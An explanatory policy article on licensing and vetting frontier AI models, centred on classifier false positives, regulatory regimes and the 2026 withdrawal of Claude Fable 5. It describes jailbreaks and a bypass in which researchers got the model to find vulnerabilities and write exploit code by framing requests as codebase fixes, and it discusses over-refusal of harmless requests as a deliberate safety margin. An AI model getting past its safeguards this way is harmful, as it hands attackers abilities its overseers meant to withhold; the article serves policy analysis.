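# Licensing of advanced AI models and the role of false positives in vetting them

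## What is a licence for an AI model, and what does "false positive" mean here?

A licence for an AI model is a permission that a developer must hold by law before it can release the model, or before it can operate at all. Governments already license drugs, banks and aircraft. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed the same for the most capable AI systems, and critics have objected that a licensing office would hold back useful products along with dangerous ones. Vetting is a broader term for any examination of a model and its safeguards before release, whether or not the examiner can stop the release.

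A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by authors at AI companies, universities and think tanks, instead defines it as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* do severe harm to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even alarming ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, for instance, and it proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules, but the white paper would leave such a program to more targeted laws. The paper concedes that its definition is too imprecise to use in a regulation.

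A capability evaluation tests whether a model can be made to do something unwanted, such as breaking into a company's network. The tester tries to draw out the behaviour with varied prompts and attacks. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described these methods as bespoke and still immature, and they wanted tests that relied less on the tester's judgment. A successful attempt shows that the model has the capability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it lacks it, because a more skilful tester may succeed later.

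A safeguard is any measure to prevent misuse of a released model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, check who holds an account, and monitor traffic. They also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. Its post on biology safeguards explains that a blocked biology question goes to a less capable model, called a fallback. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs the copy can leave the classifier out. An examiner can find in a capability evaluation that a model is able to do serious harm and still think it fit for public release, if its safeguards are strong enough to keep the public from using that ability.

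A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) separates universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which yield some information in particular circumstances. The company suspects that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. If that is right, an examiner cannot sensibly require a model to have no jailbreaks before release. It has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to block release, which is much harder to specify.

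### What happens if the examiner says no

Vetting regimes go by many names, which are a poor guide to how much power the examiner has. That power is easier to judge by what happens when the examiner objects.

A disclosure regime has no examiner to object to a model. The developer publishes its safety plan, perhaps with test results, and readers judge it for themselves. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act work this way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that both laws ask developers to disclose basic precautions against catastrophe and leave outside evaluation optional. Voluntary testing adds an examiner, who can only try to persuade the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models,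 has agreements with five companies to examine models before release. Under these agreements, a company that is told of a fault can fix it or release the model anyway.

A notice and waiting period is the first level of control that compels the developer to do anything. The developer must tell the government about the model and then wait a fixed time before releasing it. Officials who object can use that time to negotiate or look for some other legal power, but if they do nothing further, the release is lawful when the period ends. Under approval with a veto, the developer may release the model only after the government says yes, so an office can block a model simply because it has too few staff to respond.

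Any of these arrangements can also include a power of recall, which applies after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can both refuse a new drug and take an approved one off the market.

Only the veto is a licence in the strict sense, but licensing can also be de facto, when developers wait for official consent although no law requires it. The executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company shut them off for everyone. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress might look at that suspension together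 with the order, and at its effects on industry compliance. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its newest product may well treat a request to wait as an instruction.

### Licensing the model or licensing the developer

A licence can attach to a product or to a firm. Drug regulators approve each drug, while banking regulators authorise the bank and then supervise what it does. For AI, this choice determines how much a refusal harms the developer. If the regulator refuses a licence for one model, the developer can still sell its older ones. If the regulator withdraws the developer's own licence, all of its AI business stops, so a regulator might rarely dare to do this.

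Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should target firms rather than individual models. Their main objection to model-based rules concerns the trigger, the measurable property that brings a model under the law. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, a rough proxy for danger that became less reliable over time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the extra ability came partly from computing done while the model answers, which a training threshold does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead trigger the rules by something like a firm's yearly spending on AI research.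 They do not propose a licence, and they leave open how strict the rules should be.

It also matters which stage a licence covers. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a licence to deploy a model widely and, as a possible complement, a licence to develop one. They consider the development licence mainly because a check at release may come too late. Thieves can steal a model before then, and developers use their models internally long before the public sees them. They cite as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and the US register of people who handle dangerous pathogens. A development licence would cover things like security against theft and would have little to do with how a classifier treats the public's questions, so false positives become an issue at deployment.

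### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to name two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a federal agency that would license every AI project beyond some threshold of ability and could revoke licences. He also proposed specific tests for a model to pass before deployment, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread release, and for an agency with "authority to call things back". Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

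Altman qualified his proposal, telling Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do at the time. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues similarly thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looked inadequate. They warned that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk.

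Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted licensing sooner. Their one-page plan of September 2023, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which was already on the market. To be licensed, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. This was therefore mostly a licence for developers. The text does not state that the body would rule on each new model, or that a bad test result would stop a release.

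Most of these proposals used the FDA as an analogy, usually without much detail about what the FDA does. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) supplied that detail in *An FDA for AI?*. They call the FDA's method approval regulation and define it by two linked parts: the regulator requires the firm to run tests before it goes further, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many rules have only one of these parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results but did not make permission depend on them. The Blumenthal-Hawley plan comes closer, with mandatory testing and a licence, but the licence depends on having a testing programme, not on the test results.

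Licensing works mainly by tying approval to testing. A regulator that decides whether a product can launch can also set how firms must test it, because it needs results it can trust. Firms test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator's standard for launch is likely to be higher than their own. Most of the system's expense comes from these tests, and comparatively little from the agency's decision. A firm that plans to launch more products also has a reason to behave well today, because it will need the regulator's approval again.

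Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the method would carry over to AI in any simple form. Drug regulation deals with a molecule, which is easy to identify, and with harms, such as liver damage, that specialists know how to look for and can assign probabilities to. With a frontier model, it is hard to say what the regulated product is, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, and responsibility is spread over developers, the firms that build on their models, and users. The difficulty of defining the product bears directly on false positives. Classifiers are irrelevant if the product is the bare model. If it also includes the safeguards, a developer can change the product overnight by adjusting a classifier, so an approval given in June may no longer describe the product in July.

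None of this led to a federal licensing law. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a position that Fortune (2025) described as very different from his earlier one. CSIS describes the same shift in the states, where the stricter bills failed and the disclosure laws passed. In 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials revived the FDA comparison to describe the oversight they were planning. The June order then ruled out such a scheme.

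### Three errors

In statistics, a false positive is a test result that indicates something is present when it isn't. Vetting produces several kinds of false alarm, and people in the debate use the term for all of them. Here it means only the first of the three errors below, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request.

Developers make this error partly on purpose. At the 2023 hearing, Altman said that OpenAI did not think adult content was inherently harmful but could not reliably separate it from material that was, "so we refuse all of it". Similarly, the trade publication SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than its predecessors, meaning that its classifiers block some probably harmless prompts when they cannot clearly identify them as safe. For biology, Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

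The vetting body makes the second error, a mistaken hold, when it delays or blocks a model that would have been safe to release. Each error has an opposite, in which something dangerous gets through.

| | Stops something harmless | Lets something dangerous through |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard judges a request | False positive: a pupil asks how a virus enters a cell, for homework, and the classifier blocks the question | Miss: a thief presents a request for password-stealing software as a coding exercise and gets the software |
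| A vetting body judges a model | Mistaken hold: a clinic waits three months for a better note-taking assistant because officials held a model that was safe | Mistaken clearance: officials pass a model, and criminals use it to break into the clinic's records |

The two rows differ enormously in scale. A classifier decides on every request, so a developer can sample the blocked requests and count the mistakes. A vetting body decides on a few models a year, and when it holds one back, nobody can observe whether releasing it would have been harmless.

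The third error is to treat a reported jailbreak as grave when it is minor. This misjudgement of the evidence can lead a vetting body to hold a model back by mistake or, after release, to recall it needlessly. Anthropic says that this happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its statement, the technique behind the government's directive amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other available models could also find. Anthropic is defending its own product here. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, called the exact severity contested and reported that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks (CNAS, 2026). Severity is hard to judge partly because there is no common scale. Anthropic has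 since proposed one, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which rates a jailbreak by factors including how much ability it unlocks and how broadly.

The Fable 5 dispute also shows why the three errors are hard to separate in practice. Defenders ask a model to find and fix flaws in code every day, and an attacker can use the same request to find a way in. If officials class that request as dangerous, then letting it through counts as a miss, and the developer can satisfy them only by blocking it for everyone, including defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a roughly similar outcome, in which the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

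So a developer may have to accept more false positives to get a model cleared, and in that case pressure to reduce them makes approval harder. A classifier that could tell the defender from the attacker would ease this conflict, because the developer could block fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through, and an examiner would have less reason to hold up the model. But this only helps if the examiner's decision depends on the safeguards. If the required tests measure what the model can do without safeguards, or whether anyone has found a jailbreak at all, a developer could halve its false positives without getting approval any sooner.

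## Which governments already vet frontier models, and does any of it amount to a licence?

Of the governments that vet frontier models, China's comes closest to licensing them. A company may not open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the internet regulator has accepted its registration. The European Union can have a model restricted or recalled, but developers do not need its approval to release one. American and British officials test models by agreement with the developers and have no statutory power to block a release. Even so, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 at the White House's request, and launched them widely only after officials agreed. Whether the United States now has licensing in practice depends largely on how one interprets that episode.

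| Arrangement | Which models | What is tested | How long it takes | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration | Public services that could shape opinion | Content of answers; refusals, both too few and too many | Usually months | No public launch until the provider fixes the fault |
| EU: AI Act | General-purpose models, with the heaviest duties on the largest | The developer's own tests; the Commission can add its own | No wait before release | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
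| California and New York: disclosure laws | Models above a training threshold | The developer's own tests, which it describes in public | No wait before release | Fines for breaking the disclosure duties |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | Dangerous abilities and alignment | No fixed period | Advice and published findings |
| US: CAISI agreements | Models from five companies | National-security risks, often with safeguards reduced | No fixed period | Advice; the developer decides |
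| US: June order and August framework | Closed-source models that developers submit | Chiefly cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days | No stated consequence |
| US: September Accord | The signatories' models | The company's own controls | No fixed period | Repairs under the eye of the company's board |

### Laws that reach a release

China regulates services more than models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. The measures exempt research and anything not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had accepted 302 services by the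 end of 2024. The procedure is legally a filing, but in effect it is a deployment licence, because an unregistered service cannot lawfully open to the public.

The Chinese test is unusual in counting false positives. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass by blocking everything. The standard covers mainly political harms, and the questions a model should answer are on subjects like Chinese history and culture. The 5% limit is therefore a poor guide to what the limit should be for biology or hacking, where a harmless request can look exactly like a harmful one. Still, the test is a working example of a regulator making a limit on false positives a condition of launch.

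The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed S.B. 1047. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can run its own evaluation and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore can't veto a release, and officials have to build a case against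 a model before they can have it recalled.

The American states have less power than that. In California and New York, officials can punish a developer for concealing its precautions, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of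 that clause. Illinois has since legislated on frontier AI too.

### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in. The institute's staff had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and they caution that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are on. They published the results on December 1, when all three models were already on the market.

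CAISI works in much the same way. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements are meant for testing models before launch, so some of those evaluations were of advanced models that were still unreleased, which doesn't mean that CAISI blocked them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and it announced no pass mark or deadline.

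Developers often give CAISI a copy of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out how much help a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get from the model, but it cannot show testers how often the finished product refuses harmless questions.

### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 created a second channel and gave the security agencies the lead. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how capable models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to pick trusted partners to get early access, partly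 so they can use the model to defend critical infrastructure.

The benchmark only sorts models into covered and not covered. The order does not define a score above which a model is too dangerous to release, and it states no consequence for a developer whose model does badly in the review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days for the review and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The 30 days in the signed version cover only the period before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so a developer that went through the whole sequence could wait well over a month before its public launch.

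Tech Policy Press noted that the May draft already contained the denial that any of this creates a licence. In the Federal Register text, the denial applies only to what that one section of the order authorises. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a developer that felt pushed into the review could not sue based on the denial alone.

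Just Security, a legal forum, argues that a mandatory permit scheme would need a statute and that courts would quickly frustrate any attempt to run one without it. That is plausible for a written requirement. An informal request is harder to challenge, because the company has agreed to it and there may be no order for a judge to strike down.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

The White House made such a request before its framework existed. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Less than two weeks earlier, export controls had led Anthropic to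 take its newest models offline.

OpenAI agreed, though Free Press Journal reported that it had reservations about government preview requirements. Altman called the limited preview bad news and said the company had been planning an open launch. It is a little unclear how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance before getting access, which would be a much stronger form of control.

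Published reports give little detail about what officials examined. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), a second-hand account on an e-commerce site, reports that there were roughly 20 partners and that the Commerce Department's AI standards body evaluated the models before clearance because of their strength in coding, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, and it released the models to everyone on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. This was 13 days after the preview began. On launch day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries over the preceding weeks and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026).

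If some of those changes made the safeguards stricter, GPT-5.6 may have reached the public with more false positives than OpenAI had intended, much as Fable 5 came back with a more sensitive classifier. This is conjecture, but the length of a delay would not measure such an effect. Even a short delay can burden users if the developer ended it by agreeing to block more of their requests.

### The unpublished framework and the Accord

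The framework was due by August 1. The White House said it had met the deadline, and it presented the framework to companies at a staff-level meeting on August 4 but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic things the public did not know, including which models were covered.

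Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review. Meanwhile, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a review could restrict researchers' use of their company's best model for up to a month, as well as delay its launch.

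Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible. A nearly finished model can arrive with its classifiers in place, so reviewers could measure the false positives ordinary users would face, but the accounts of the briefing don't mention any such measurement. Semafor had reported beforehand that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it mainly changed the paperwork for those tests.

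The framework excludes open-weight models, and the document reportedly says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. As Nolan points out, this exempts the Chinese open models that Washington worries about most. The review therefore applies only to models that their developers can still adjust or withdraw, and mistaken clearances are arguably easiest to correct for those models.

On September 29 the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists its four recommendations. A developer should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and alignment and prevent its models from launching cyberattacks. It should also put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, hire an external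 auditor to check them, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and any repairs.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, while Trump called them "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. The auditor reports to the company, so the board could still allow a model that failed its audit to go on sale.

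### The releases since September

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, a month after pausing it for triggering safety protocols. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a private safety lab, neither of which has any authority over a release.

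The review of GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to follow because one of the private testers published its dates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began on October 26 and ended with a final report on November 13, four days before the public launch. SecureBio received several versions of the model, some with safeguards switched off and some with the full set that customers would get. With the separate classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although previous OpenAI models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Customers would not have noticed the gap, because every version with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout.

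This is a good result for voluntary testing. A reviewer with no veto found a weakness and got it repaired, and the assessment took only 18 days. It probably helped that the repair was easy and OpenAI had no reason to resist it. A finding that required months of retraining would be a much harder test of the arrangement. The repair also dealt with misses, which a developer can always reduce by making the model refuse more, so a reviewer who checks only dangerous requests will not notice if the model starts refusing harmless ones.

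Google and Anthropic also have agreements with CAISI. But an agreement does not show that CAISI examined a particular model or that the developer waited for the outcome, so we cannot infer from these agreements how officials treated Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Is this de facto licensing?

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the US government now licenses frontier models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June, asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6, gave its consent in July, and then finished review rules that it would not publish. Conner sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat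 to the developer of every future frontier model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares little of Conner's politics, but he told Nolan that officials were "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

The administration says participation is voluntary, and formally it is, because no law penalises a developer for staying out of the review. The Accord also fits poorly with the idea that the government is determined to license models. When announcing it, Trump told reporters that these models were very hard for outsiders to get into, and he praised the companies for policing themselves.

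Conner's argument fits the facts of GPT-5.6 better. OpenAI wanted an open launch, but it restricted access at the government's request and waited for official consent before opening it, although no law required this. The company may have had its own reasons to comply, but Altman's "bad news" remark makes it hard to describe the delay as the company's preference.

It is less clear that one such episode amounts to a system. Conner writes that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests, and his main example is Anthropic. Yet HSF Kramer, a law firm that also doubts how voluntary the review is, reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release and had worked with it to reduce risks. The government still imposed the export controls. The case is therefore weak evidence that the government punishes developers who stay out of the review,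 though it better supports the conclusion that taking part does not protect developers.

In that respect the American arrangement gives developers less than a licence would. A drug company with an approved product has a legal right to sell it, and the FDA has to follow a procedure to take that right away. OpenAI got a green light, which is not a legal status. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns American developers that the government can suspend their main products with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That label seems more accurate for the system as a whole, while "de facto licensing" seems right for what happened to GPT-5.6.

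The threat behind the requests remains, because the Commerce Department can still impose export restrictions on a single company by letter. HSF Kramer advises that staying out of the review carries significant risk for that reason. If lawyers give enough clients that advice, a voluntary scheme can become nearly compulsory without further government action. A developer could settle whether the administration's description or Conner's is right by declining a request to wait and releasing its model on its own schedule. Conner's would be right if a letter from the Commerce Department arrived that week, and the administration's if nothing happened.

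## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, and what brought it back?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launching it, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards. The model returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier, which produced more false positives in coding. This is the clearest case so far of false positives being a factor in deciding whether the public may use a model.

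### One model, two products

On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was released to the public. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

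Anthropic set those safeguards to block a great deal, leaving a wide safety margin. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, without falling back to an older Opus model. That figure is a poor measure of false positives because it doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, and it averages security professionals with people who never mention code. The professionals noticed the blocks at once. In an open letter a few days later, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), security experts recalled that the guardrails had been a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

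Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said nobody found a universal jailbreak, although SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the UK institute had made some progress towards a serious one.

Accounts differ on how far the US government had agreed to the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had announced the date to the government several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the deployment. The first account describes a lack of objection rather than approval, and both come from Anthropic's side.

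### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. The warning was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model or Amazon had done so unprompted. Officials consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

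The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of the next day. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An Anthropic source instead told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Amodei did not promise to pull the model, and officials themselves say that he asked for more time and information. They disagree about how much officials had told him by then.

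The order reached Anthropic shortly before 5:30 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This was a literal licence requirement, but it applied only to foreign nationals' access, and releasing the models to Americans remained lawful. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

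Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law, and an expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who runs export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. The NSA had, however, looked at Amazon's evidence.

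### What the government feared

Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a more specific suspicion, that a Chinese group had already gained access, but could not establish how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company.

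The government's concern makes sense even without that suspicion. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, and Amazon had got past one of them within two days of the launch. On June 12, officials could not know whether a patient attacker could use the same technique to unlock more dangerous abilities. If not, a pause would have done little harm, but Amodei declined to promise one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated".

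The order was poorly suited to this concern, though. An American criminal, whom the order did not cover, could use a bypass just as well, and Anthropic already barred use from within China. A narrower pause for investigation would have looked moderate by comparison.

Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for regulating firms and briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Because the motive is uncertain, the case is an unreliable guide to how officials would treat another company.

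### How much did the bypass give away?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other available models.

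Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it had outside support. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post by Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who read the Amazon report and concluded that the researchers had only drawn out "capabilities defenders need". Anthropic had given her the report, though she said it was not paying her. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the open letter against the order, which gathered more than 100 signatories, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They also argued that other models could do the same. It is less clear how many of them had seen the report.

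A weaker model matched Amazon's results, which shows that those particular results were not dangerous. But the government wanted to know how far the technique could have gone, and the match does not settle that. Anthropic says the technique reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

That description fits most of what Amazon found, but it fits the exploit code less well. Anthropic later published a list of what its classifiers should catch. It classed finding flaws that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use" and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which the company expects to block for Fable 5 until it can limit such work to people it knows. An official could therefore fairly call the demonstration a miss by the classifiers, though a small one if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

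### The demand to fix every bypass

Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled models over a narrow bypass, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This argument is persuasive against requiring models to have no bypasses at all, since no developer could meet that requirement.

The government's stated demand was narrower. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix a reported bypass or withdraw the model until it did. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. So the demand applied to a handful of models and known faults, and a developer can meet it, as Anthropic did in under three weeks.

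However, when a fault closely resembles legitimate work, meeting this requirement hinders that work too. A critic of the order, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), argued that Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A classifier can leave the ability in place, but defenders still lose the use of it. If a developer has to close every reported bypass regardless of severity, and testers keep finding narrow ones, each repair will tend to widen the range of blocked requests.

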